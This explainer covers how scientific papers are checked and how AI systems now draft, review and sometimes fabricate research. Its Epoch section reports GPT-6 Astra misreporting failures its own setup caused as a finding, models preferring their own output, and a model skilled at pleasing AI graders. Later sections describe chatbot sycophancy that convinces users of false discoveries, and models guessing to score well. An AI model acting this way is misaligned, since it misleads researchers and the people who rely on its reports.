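# AI systems as research collaborators and the risk of automated, low-quality scientific papers

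## How scientific papers are written, checked and published

A scientific paper is a written account of research that other researchers can read, build on and cite. Scientists now use artificial intelligence (AI) at almost every stage of producing one, including searching earlier work, writing code, drafting text and assessing other people's papers. Some AI systems produce whole papers without human help. The same tools make it easy to produce papers that nobody has checked, and many researchers fear that these will overwhelm the body of published research. How justified this fear is depends partly on how much papers were checked before AI, which was less than outsiders tend to assume.

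### From idea to preprint

Suppose three researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, think they have a better way to train a program that sorts medical images. They begin by searching the literature to see whether anyone has tried the idea and which existing methods theirs has to outperform. Nobody outside the group checks this search, so if they miss an important earlier paper, they may hear of it months later from a reviewer who happens to know it, or they may never hear of it.

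Researchers then run the experiments, which means writing code, choosing data, and deciding which runs count and which were false starts. Their supervisor may check the results line by line or, if busy, only glance at a chart. The workflow artifacts (the code, logs, raw outputs and plans produced along the way) stay on the group's computers unless the group decides to share them or a publisher requires it.

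Papers are short, so researchers leave out a good deal when they write up their work. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, allows nine pages for the main part of a submission. In *Reproducibility and replicability in research*, a survey of 452 professors in the United States and India, those who had only partly managed to repeat someone else's study mostly blamed missing detail in the published paper. One engineer in India described trying a range of settings for models whose original settings had not been listed, and still falling short of the published performance.

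At this point the three can post their paper as a preprint, a version made public before peer review, on a server such as arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics, computer science and several other fields. Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in the subject first check that each submission fits its category, has the form and tone of a scholarly article, and contains original research that the field would care about. They can reject work that looks plagiarized or fabricated, but they do not test whether the results are right or send the authors comments. Once arXiv announces the paper, it becomes part of the permanent record, and anyone may cite it the same day.

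### What reviewers check

The three also submit the paper to a conference or journal for peer review, in which other researchers assess it and an editor uses their reports to decide whether to publish it. The editor first judges whether the paper merits review, then invites reviewers until enough agree, typically three.

A reviewer's job is mostly reading. *A Guide to an Effective Peer Review* recommends reading the manuscript twice, first for the broad picture, perhaps with a brief literature search to see whether the work is new, and then section by section. Under the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines, reviewers judge whether the work is sound, clear, significant and original. Reviewers of a theoretical paper should examine the core of a proof but need not verify every line. NeurIPS encourages authors to upload their code but does not require reviewers to read it or any other supplementary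 material. A reviewer of the medical-image paper can tell whether the experiment, as described, would support the claim, but mostly takes it on trust that the experiment happened as described and that the code does what the text reports.

Other fields work similarly. Medical journals rarely require data and code, according to *Peer review of clinical and translational research manuscripts*, so a statistical reviewer cannot vouch that the authors programmed their analysis correctly. Most of the reviewers interviewed for *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US* did not request code or data unless the conference required it. Reviewers may not run the code even when they receive it. One respondent to the survey of professors admitted being unwilling to do so under time pressure.

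*CODECHECK*, a proposal for running authors' code during review, reports that the editor Tsuyoshi Miyakawa asked for the raw data behind 41 manuscripts before sending them out for review. Authors withdrew 21 of them, and the journal rejected 19 of the remaining 20. This is a small sample from one editor, and an author can have innocent reasons for withdrawing. Still, without the request, all 41 would have gone to reviewers who had never seen the data.

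References get even less attention. A reviewer may notice that a well-known paper is missing or misdescribed, but rarely looks up every entry in the list. NeurIPS makes authors responsible for all their references.

Economics has the best-known exception. Before the American Economic Association's journals publish a paper, the data editor's team examines its data and code and tries to reproduce the results. The team has written 4,470 reports on about 2,791 manuscripts, according to the AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA data editing*.

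Results vary widely when researchers rerun published analyses. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* reports a reanalysis of 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. More than 85% of the published claims could be reproduced from the authors' own files. When the teams varied the analysis, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction. *Insights from the SwissRN Computational Reproducibility Hackathon 2025* cites two audits with worse results. In one, 74% of more than 9,000 archived scripts in R, a language for statistics, failed to run without error on a clean computer. The other could reproduce only about a quarter of the claims it examined, although the articles were covered by a sharing policy. The script failures suggest that hardly anyone had tried to run the scripts on another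 computer, but they don't mean that three-quarters of the findings were wrong, because a script can fail for a trivial reason such as a missing software package.

After the reviewers' reports come in, the editor decides whether to accept the paper. At NeurIPS, this job falls to area chairs, senior researchers who each oversee a batch of papers and rarely overrule reviewers who all agree. Researchers who later cite the paper don't have to show that they have checked it, or even read it closely. Errors tend to surface when someone tries to build on the result. About 60% of the American professors in the survey and 53% of the Indian ones had tried to replicate others' work. Of those who had tried, only 34% of the Americans and 15% of the Indians reported a result that confirmed the original. Few journals regularly publish replication attempts, so many failures probably never reach the people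 who cite the original paper.

### Why researchers write so much and review for nothing

Committees that hire, promote and fund scientists often lack the time or specialist knowledge to judge the work themselves. They rely instead on what The Transmitter's *Lack of reviewers threatens robustness of neuroscience literature* calls secondary signals, mainly peer-reviewed publications, which are also easy to count. Professors in the survey reported significant pressure to publish. Apart from missing data and unclear methods, the problem they raised most often was that nobody rewards repeating a study. When asked what would help, roughly three-quarters in each country chose changes to how publishing works.

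Publishers have their own financial incentive to publish more papers. Printing schedules and page counts used to limit how many articles a journal could carry. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026), on DSHR's Blog, describes how the web removed that limit and how many journals now charge authors a fee for each article. A journal that depends on these fees earns more by accepting more papers, and the worst of them, which critics call predatory journals, accept nearly anything.

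Reviewing brings almost no such reward. Researchers do it as a voluntary service, and universities give it little weight in hiring and promotion, according to *The limitations to our understanding of peer review*. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) estimated that reviewers worldwide spent over 100 million hours on journal papers in 2020, and that the time of US reviewers alone was worth more than $1.5 billion. Both figures are probably too low, since the data covered only some journals. *The political economy of academic publishing* estimated that Austrian social scientists each received nearly 17 review requests in 2019 and completed about 7.5 reviews, which took 7.35 hours each, or some 55 hours a year.

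When scientists refuse review requests, they delay the process and can also give strongly opinionated reviewers more influence. In a survey by The Transmitter, editors at major neuroscience journals said that scientists accept only 20 to 50% of review requests. Suppose a field has 100 people, of whom 16 strongly opinionated ones always agree to review and the other 84 agree a fifth of the time. If an editor writes to everyone, all 16 of the first group and about 17 of the second will accept. The opinionated 16% of the field will then make up nearly half of the available reviewers and hold the majority in about half of all three-person panels drawn from them.

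Some conference organizers now penalize late or negligent reviewers. At NeurIPS, an author who is late with a review temporarily loses access to the reviews of their own paper, as do their co-authors, and a grossly negligent reviewer may have their paper rejected. Others propose paying reviewers. Peer review was already short of careful readers before the recent growth in submissions.

### What a language model does

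A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. It processes text as tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until its predictions fit a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, they typically use people's ratings of its answers to make it helpful and get it to follow instructions.

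This procedure does not involve looking anything up. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research*, stress that the same mechanism produces both accurate and made-up statements, and that they sound equally confident, so readers cannot reliably tell them apart by the wording. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for fluent output that is false or has no source. In science, the notorious kind is a citation to a work that does not exist.

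In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then among the best openly available models, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

A later paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), traces such answers to two causes, one of which lies in pretraining. Suppose we use the model to classify statements, half of them true and half false, by labelling a statement true whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that the rate at which the model generates falsehoods is at least about twice the error rate of this classification, minus two correction terms. Those terms are small when false statements far outnumber true ones and the model's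 probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore generate some false birthdays.

A model can learn the patterns in spelling and grammar, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. In a simplified setting, the proof implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong because the training text repeats it many times.

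Fine-tuning reduces hallucination, but the second cause arises at this stage. Most tests of LLMs give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that answers "I don't know" when unsure. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three-quarters wrong, yet scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for errors in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. They tested four leading models of the time with this penalty, and all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

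Scientific writing is full of details that are risky by this argument, such as an exact sample size or the year of an obscure article. Sharpton and colleagues add that hallucination appears to be more common on obscure topics, though the evidence is still developing. Overall, hallucination has become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release on an international assessment of AI. Part of the remedy is that most assistants can now search the web and run code, so a model can look up a reference instead of predicting one. But it can still find the right paper and misreport it, which is harder to catch than a reference that doesn't exist.

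An AI agent is an LLM that uses such tools to work towards a goal over many steps, without a person approving each one. Our three researchers could give an agent their idea and have it search the literature, write and run the code, and draft the text. Mistakes can then build on one another. An agent that got each step right 95% of the time and never caught a mistake would finish 20 steps without error about 36% of the time. Real agents catch some mistakes because code that crashes returns an error message, but a flawed comparison between two methods produces no such message.

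### From SCIgen to ChatGPT

Computer-generated papers are older than LLMs. In 2005 three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jeremy Stribling, Dan Aguayo and Max Krohn, wrote SCIgen, a program that produces random computer science papers complete with graphs and citations. It uses a context-free grammar, a set of hand-written rules that build sentences from templates, and fills the gaps in them at random with terms such as "distributed hash tables". According to MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen*, the aim was "to maximize amusement, rather than coherence".

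The students sent two of these papers to a conference that had been spamming researchers with invitations. The organizers rejected one and accepted the other, "Rooter: A Methodology for the Typical Unification of Access Points and Redundancy", as a "non-reviewed" paper, according to MIT News' *Prank research paper makes the grade*. The prank showed that the conference would accept a paper without review, but it did not fool a reviewer. The organizers withdrew the invitation after the hoax became public, and the students held their own session of random talks in the same hotel. Other people then used the program, SCIgen, seriously, or at least without admitting it. In 2013 the publishers IEEE and Springer removed more than 120 papers after a French researcher found that they had been generated with SCIgen, according to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*.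 Springer later released software that detects such papers automatically.

SCIgen papers were accepted where nobody read them. Any computer scientist who read a paragraph of one would have seen that it was meaningless, so one attentive reader was enough to keep a paper out.

Moderators used to judge a submission partly by how well it engaged with the relevant literature and methods. That check weakened after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on an LLM, because an LLM can imitate such engagement. A chatbot's paragraph on image classifiers is grammatical and on topic, uses the field's terms correctly and describes a plausible experiment, whether or not anyone performed it. Paul Ginsparg, a physicist at Cornell University who co-founded arXiv, calls low-quality AI-generated papers an "existential threat" to the system. DSHR's Blog quotes him as saying that moderators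 often cannot pick them out from the abstract, "or even by just skimming full text".

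## What AI does as a research collaborator

People who argue about AI in science often mix up three roles. A tool does a bounded task, and the researcher can usually see whether the task is done. A collaborator proposes ideas, criticises them and carries out work under a person's direction. An author answers for the result. If someone finds an error, the author has to explain it, correct or retract the paper, and accept the damage to their reputation.

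When one of the three researchers with the new method for sorting medical images has a model turn a table of results into a chart, she is using it as a tool. When she asks it which rival methods to compare theirs against, has it write the code for two of them, and argues with it about an odd result, she is using it as a collaborator. She can do both with the same model within an hour, so "tool" and "collaborator" describe uses of a system rather than kinds of system. The difference is who makes the choices that could change the finding. The colour of a chart's bars doesn't affect the finding, but the choice of rival methods can decide whether the new method looks good at all.

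Authorship depends on taking responsibility for the work, not on how much of it someone did. A professor can answer for work done by a student and a model, and a model could do everything in a paper without being its author.

### What models do at each stage

Biologists now acknowledge using LLMs almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They use LLMs for tasks including literature review, writing and coding. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys developments through June 2026 at eight stages of research, from finding an idea to publicising the finished paper. It finds that models do best when a task has a clear structure and something outside the model to check against, and worst when it calls for novelty or scientific judgment.

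AI models will supply research ideas on request, and many of these look promising until someone implements them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test of whether agents can do better, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The agents had to find an improvement in machine learning as good as one that human researchers had recently published in a paper the models had never seen. The human improvement was a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best agent achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. These results are early and rely on a comparison with one human paper, so the exact figure may not mean much.

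A low success rate matters less when a test can separate good ideas from bad ones. According to Linford's *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (2026), OpenAI reported that 35 of 322 proteins designed by its GPT-6.2 model, about one in nine, attached to their targets in the laboratory. A biologist can work with that rate because the laboratory test picks out the successes, whereas a historian could not use a source that was right so rarely.

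Developers of literature search tools have mostly stopped relying on what the model learned in training. Meiklejohn explains the benefit in *Science at LLM Speed*. The system has to attach each claim to a passage it has retrieved, so although the model itself is no more trustworthy than before, an expert can open the document and check whether it supports the claim.

Some evidence suggests that researchers now search more widely. De Vaan and colleagues found that LLM-assisted papers had more diverse citations than other papers, with a notable increase in books, according to *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), an article from the chemical engineers' association AIChE. But they could not evaluate whether the citations were appropriate, and citing more books doesn't help readers if the researchers haven't read them. The same article cites a study of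 specialist search tools, including the legal tool Lexis+ AI. These tools returned false information or attributed a claim to a real source that did not support it between 17% and 33% of the time. Newer tools probably do better.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, randomly assigned people to work on a coding task with one of two models from Anthropic's Claude family, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of their own working time to make the same program run faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task. Because it compared two models, it does not show how much either one speeds up a researcher who had been working without AI.

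METR's task also suited the models well, since timing a program is enough to check the result. An analysis of medical images has no equivalent check. Kong and colleagues point out that generated code can run without errors while implementing the wrong algorithm.

Models have advanced furthest in mathematics. Readers can check a proof however it was found, and if it is in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step. In November 2026 PSI's research system, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum speedups, the advantage quantum computers can have over ordinary ones. It had the proof by the third day, according to Linford's *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026). Kong and colleagues finished their survey before this, and in mathematics at least, their doubts about novel ideas are out of date. Ideas in machine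 learning have to be tested in slow and noisy experiments, which may be why the agents in InnovationEval did so much worse.

Researchers also use models to answer reviewers and to turn papers into posters, slides and social media posts. Kong and colleagues describe replies to reviewers that promise revisions nobody later makes, and summaries that simplify results beyond what the evidence supports. They conclude that results are most reliable when AI handles the mechanical work of retrieval, drafting and coding, and researchers keep control of design and interpretation.

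### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to measure how much of a researcher's judgment a model can replace by testing models on its own employees' work. In October 2026, its staff gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about the same context as a new employee, had its own workspace and Google account, and attempted each task once without human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

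In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch graded AI systems' work against a rubric of what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. The highest-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues say that if a person had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

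In November Epoch tested six newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many standard benchmarks into one scale, so the index doesn't reflect the large difference in how well they do the job. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, and is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. Epoch's staff graded by hand, so that last skill may not have helped. Mowshowitz's account is one commentator's impression, but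 it fits the gap and could explain it.

The same faults recurred in the research tasks. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. Such faults can produce false results. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities, although its own setup had caused them.

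Epoch's test likely understates what a model can do when working with a person. A colleague who saw that more than a fifth of the answers were missing would probably have asked why, but the test didn't allow for this. It also leaves out a basic chart-making task, which Epoch dropped because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. The models' preference for their own output is more worrying for everyday use, because many researchers ask a model to check the work it has just done.

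### Why journals do not accept an AI as an author

In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT was released, a few papers listed it as an author. Within months, two bodies whose advice many journals follow decided against this. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets authorship rules for much of medicine, and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journals and publishers in all fields. Both reason that an AI system cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work.

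The ICMJE spells out the first premise in four conditions, all of which an author must meet:

1. The author has contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to obtaining, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. The author has drafted the text or revised it critically.
3. The author has approved the final version.
4. The author agrees to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

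A model can do what the first two conditions describe, so the argument against AI authorship rests on approval and accountability. COPE adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licences.

The legal point is the weakest support for the second premise, because legislatures decide what counts as a legal entity and could decide differently. Accountability is a better reason. A model with access to the workflow artifacts might explain an analysis more fully than a scientist who has half forgotten it, but the scientist may lose a grant or a job for publishing a false result, and so has a reason to check it first. Journals cannot penalize a model in the same way, and its developer may have retired it by the time anyone finds the mistake.

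A company could take responsibility for a model's work, but the model itself still wouldn't be responsible. In October 2026, for example, a sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of the 722 mathematics manuscripts it had just posted, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*.

Critics object that human co-authors often cannot answer for the whole paper either. A statistician on a cancer study usually can't judge the laboratory work, and in 2015 two teams of particle physicists published a joint paper with more than 5,000 authors, few of whom could have explained all of it. The critics argue that journals that accept these people as authors cannot reject an AI model for being unable to answer for the whole paper.

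The ICMJE's conditions don't require every author to be able to check everything. An author must know which co-author is responsible for which part, have confidence in their integrity, and help get questions answered. A statistician who can't judge the laboratory work can still name the co-author who can. If a model did the laboratory analysis and no person has taken responsibility for it, no one is responsible for answering a reader's questions about it. So the fact that authors share responsibility does not show that a model can take some of it.

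The objection is stronger against what journals do in practice. Senior scientists are sometimes listed as authors on papers to which they contributed little, and journals rarely find out. A chatbot listed as an author can be identified by its name, so the rule is much easier to enforce against chatbots than against these scientists.

Agents4Science 2025, a conference its organisers set up as an experiment, required papers to have an AI system as first author. One paper it accepted was an LLM-written study of how to detect attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The study came from the project that Trehan describes in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*.

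### Who gets the credit

Author lists and reference lists both give credit. Leaving an AI model off the author list does not harm the model. The more serious problem is that AI can fail to credit people whose ideas it used.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, made by AI, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. The proof settles half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which has a million-dollar reward. Five outside experts appointed by OpenAI accepted the computer-checked version in November, before OpenAI had released the 1,147-page written one, according to Linford's *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026). The same experts, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026),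 said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the earlier human work on which the proof rests had not received proper credit.

Their complaint carries weight because OpenAI picked them and they had just endorsed the result. It also points to a limit of computer checking. The program that checks a Lean proof confirms that each step follows from the ones before, but it does not record who first thought of the approach or in which paper. A model has learned from an enormous number of papers and has no reliable record of where an idea came from unless it looks the source up again. A specialist who knows the history of the problem has to add the missing attributions.

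Human mathematicians also forget to cite each other, and referees sometimes catch it. But the omission matters more when a company announces a famous result. Someone who spent years on the groundwork for a Millennium Prize problem has a lot to lose if the announcement leaves them out. Readers lose too, because the earlier papers may be the best place to learn why the method works.

### False breakthroughs

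OpenAI had five physicists to examine its proof. Someone working alone at home may have only the chatbot that helped produce the idea, and chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers use people's ratings to fine-tune chatbots, and people like to hear that they are right.

As a result, many people wrongly believe they have made a scientific discovery. In September 2025 a writer on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI researchers, published a guide for such people, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (eggsyntax, 2025), which lists the typical signs. The person has never published peer-reviewed research in the area. They have talked to the model at length, or have its memory switched on. The theory often concerns physics, mathematics, AI or consciousness, combines several fields in a new way, and uses words such as "recursive",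 "fractal" and "quantum". The model may have told them that they are brilliant, that they are not crazy, or even that their doubts show the theory is valid.

Agreement of this kind is almost no evidence that a theory is sound. Suppose 10,000 people bring theories to a chatbot and 100 of the theories are sound. If the chatbot praises 95% of the sound theories and 90% of the unsound ones, it praises 95 sound theories and 8,910 unsound ones. A praised theory then has about a 1% chance of being sound, the same as before the chatbot praised it.

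The guide proposes three checks:

1. Give the theory to a strong model that has never discussed it, with memory and personalisation turned off, and ask for a critical assessment. The request should not reveal whose theory it is, because models tend to validate work that the user presents as their own. The person should decide beforehand how much weight the answer will get, and should not take a bad verdict back to the first model, which will probably explain it away.
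2. State a specific, testable hypothesis with numbers in it, design an experiment that could prove it wrong, publicly register the prediction in advance, and run the experiment.
3. Write the shortest and clearest possible version, link to the assessment, the registration and the data, and politely ask other people for feedback.

Suppose the fresh model in the made-up example approves 90% of the sound theories and 10% of the unsound ones. It then approves 90 sound theories and 990 unsound ones. Passing the check raises a person's chance of being right from 1% to about 8%, so they are still probably wrong. The guide similarly warns that a theory that survives the first two checks may well be false.

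The second check drew the most criticism. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the post, objected that much good science has no hypothesis or experiment, such as observational studies and new explanations of existing results. He would ask whether the person knows the state of the art in the field and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. Eggsyntax largely agreed, and worried about discouraging people who are doing valid work, but kept the check because people fooled by a chatbot would decide that any exception covered them. The check is too narrow as a description of science, but it seems about right as a first filter for people in this position, since many of their theories make no definite, testable claim.

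Real AI discoveries have become much more common since 2025, which makes it harder to dismiss every claim of this kind. The guide says that a model's involvement is no reason to reject an idea. Mathematics now offers a better check than asking another chatbot. The guide exempts pure mathematics from the experiment, but an amateur who claims a theorem can have a model write the proof in Lean. Lean checks the proof mechanically, so flattery cannot affect the result, though the amateur still has to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. No such program exists for physics or the study of consciousness.

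### Hard cases

If a Brazilian chemist writes a paper in Portuguese and a model translates it into English, the chemist is the author and the model is a tool. Human translators aren't listed as authors either. If she reads little English, she may not notice if the translation changes "may reduce" to "reduces". She is still responsible for the English version, so she needs a colleague to read it.

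Suppose a mathematician gives a model an open problem in a single prompt, receives a proof, spends two weeks checking it and submits it to a journal. Nobody directed the model while it worked, so it was not a collaborator, and the paper is fully AI-generated. Yet the mathematician does what an author does, because they can explain every line and will have to correct the paper if a line is wrong. The ICMJE's first condition for authorship is a substantial contribution to the work, and an editor could decide that choosing the problem and checking the proof meet it or that they fall short. If they fall short, the paper would have no eligible author, even though a competent person takes responsibility for it. The conditions rest on the assumption that the person who answers for a piece of research also did a good part of it, which was nearly always true until recently.

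In the last case, a researcher has an agent produce a paper, then submits it under their own name without reading it. Under the ICMJE's conditions, this person is not an author, since they neither drafted nor revised the text and cannot meaningfully have approved it. The same would be true of a professor who signs a student's paper unread. Journals and preprint servers can still penalize the person named on the paper, and penalties for submitting unchecked AI text work this way. But if a reader asks why a fifth of the data is missing, that person cannot answer without consulting the model.

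## Drafting with AI, and how much of the literature it has touched

Submitting an unread paper is an extreme case. More often, researchers do the work themselves and ask a model to help write it up. In a survey of 5,000 researchers by the journal *Nature*, 28% said they had used AI to edit their papers. About 8% had used it to write a first draft, to translate a paper or to summarise other people's articles for their own, according to Gavi's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?*. About 90% had no objection to using AI to edit or translate a paper, and 65% found it acceptable for AI to write all or part of one, according to the World Economic Forum's *Should AI write research papers?*.

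### What authors ask for

A request is riskier when the model has to supply more of the content and when the author has less to check the result against. Correcting grammar should be the safest request, since the author can compare the two versions line by line. But models may change more than the author asked for. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three models 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, along with an expert's comments on each. One student had concluded that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready. Asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages, but still concluded that America was not ready and removed the "perhaps".

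Requests to restructure or shorten a text give the model more freedom. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked for a general revision, GPT-5-mini reduced a paragraph listing four objections to self-driving cars to a remark that the technology was imperfect. The students' own revisions were smaller and varied in direction, while the models shifted nearly all the essays in the same direction. These were opinion essays, and the models were their makers' smaller, cheaper ones, so a stronger model may follow a narrow instruction more closely. But scientific papers also depend on small words, and removing "perhaps" can make a guess read as a result.

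Translation is riskier for an author who can't read the result well, like the Brazilian chemist who might miss a dropped "may". Drafting whole sections is riskier still. If our three researchers give a model their table of results and ask for a discussion section, the model has to supply its own explanations, comparisons and references, some of which may be false. The researchers have no earlier version to compare the draft with, so they must check each statement against their data and the literature.

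People may edit AI drafts less because the drafts read well. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which experts edited human-written and AI-generated abstracts for an imaginary conference. When the experts did not know which was which, they changed the AI-generated ones less, often because they found them more readable. Other experts then accepted or rejected the edited abstracts, and the source made no difference to their decisions, so light editing may have been enough. But readability is a poor guide to quality. In a medical comparison cited in *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences*, ChatGPT's abstracts were more readable than the originals but worse overall.

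### Counting excess words

Few authors disclose that they used a model, so researchers estimate how many did from the words in their papers. LLMs overuse certain words, such as "delves" and "showcasing". Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed an idea from studies of the COVID-19 pandemic, which estimated its toll by comparing deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They applied it to the words in 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers:

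1. For each word and each year, they counted the share of abstracts that contained it at least once.
2. They drew a straight line through the shares for 2021 and 2022 and extended it to 2024. This gave the share to expect if ChatGPT had never appeared. They left out 2023 because LLMs could already have affected it.
3. They subtracted the expected share from the observed one. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, so LLMs had probably processed at least 5.2% of them.
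4. They repeated the count for groups of words, asking whether an abstract contained at least one word in the group.

New topics can also bring new words. In 2021 the excess words were mostly nouns tied to a subject, such as "coronavirus". Of the 454 excess words in 2024, 379 were style words that could appear in a paper on any subject, and two-thirds of those were verbs. The projection worked well in ordinary years, with no word exceeding its expected share by more than one percentage point from 2013 to 2019.

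A group of 291 rare words and a separate group of 10 common words gave gaps of 13.6 and 13.4 percentage points. Kobak and colleagues concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

An example with invented numbers shows why this was only a minimum. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers, 500 of them written with a model's help. Judging by earlier years, 20% of papers would contain a word from a short list of marker words if nobody used a model. The 500 papers written without a model match this rate, so 100 of them contain one. Models favour these words, so 300 of the other 500 do. In total, 400 papers, or 40%, contain a marker word. The gap is 20 points, although the true share of AI-assisted papers is 50%.

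The gap misses 200 assisted papers that contain none of the words. It also misses 100 that do contain one but would have contained one anyway. The correct calculation divides the gap by the difference between the two groups' rates:

share of assisted papers = (observed rate − rate without a model) ÷ (rate with a model − rate without a model)

In the example, this is (40% − 20%) ÷ (60% − 20%), or 50%. But in reality nobody knows the rate with a model. It cannot exceed 100%, so using 100% in the formula gives a minimum, here 20% ÷ 80%, or 25%.

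Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, use this formula with a longer list of words, so that almost every assisted paper should contain at least one. The minimum is then close to the true share. Suppose a longer list in our example matches 300 of the 500 unassisted papers and all 500 assisted ones. The expected rate is 60% and the observed rate is 80%. The gap is still 20 points, but dividing it by 40% gives the correct answer of 50%.

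The list can also be too long. If nearly every paper written without a model contains one of the words, the formula divides by almost zero, and a small error in the projection can change the result greatly. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore tried lists of many lengths, discarded the unstable ones and took the highest remaining estimate. In simulated collections of papers, this came within two percentage points of the true share. The simulation tested the arithmetic but not the projection, because the simulated human authors never changed their vocabulary.

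The estimate for 2024 abstracts rose from 13.5% to 31% mainly because the earlier figure was the unadjusted gap. Some of the rise may also come from the choice of papers, since the first figure covers all of PubMed and the second covers open-access papers in PubMed Central, an archive of full texts.

### Nearly nine papers in ten

Holzwarth and colleagues applied their method to the full texts of about 1.2 million English-language papers in PubMed Central. They estimate that 52% of the papers from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025 show signs of LLM-assisted writing. Their estimate for December 2025 is 89%.

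A paper counts towards these totals if its authors used a model for any part of it. In December 2025, an estimated 78% of discussion sections, 58% of results sections and 54% of methods sections showed signs of AI use. Kobak finds the results figure worrying because models can make up data, according to a Chinese news report by 王 (2026), *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*. But an author who used a model only to correct the grammar of a results section could have left the same signs, so the figure doesn't show that any data were made up.

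The strongest objection comes from astronomy. In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) applied the same method to the full texts of astronomy papers and got 47% for 2025. They got 51% when they applied it to ten words that there is no reason to expect models to favour, including "galaxy" and "redshift". The median astronomy paper had grown from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and because a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word, the method counted some of this growth as AI use.

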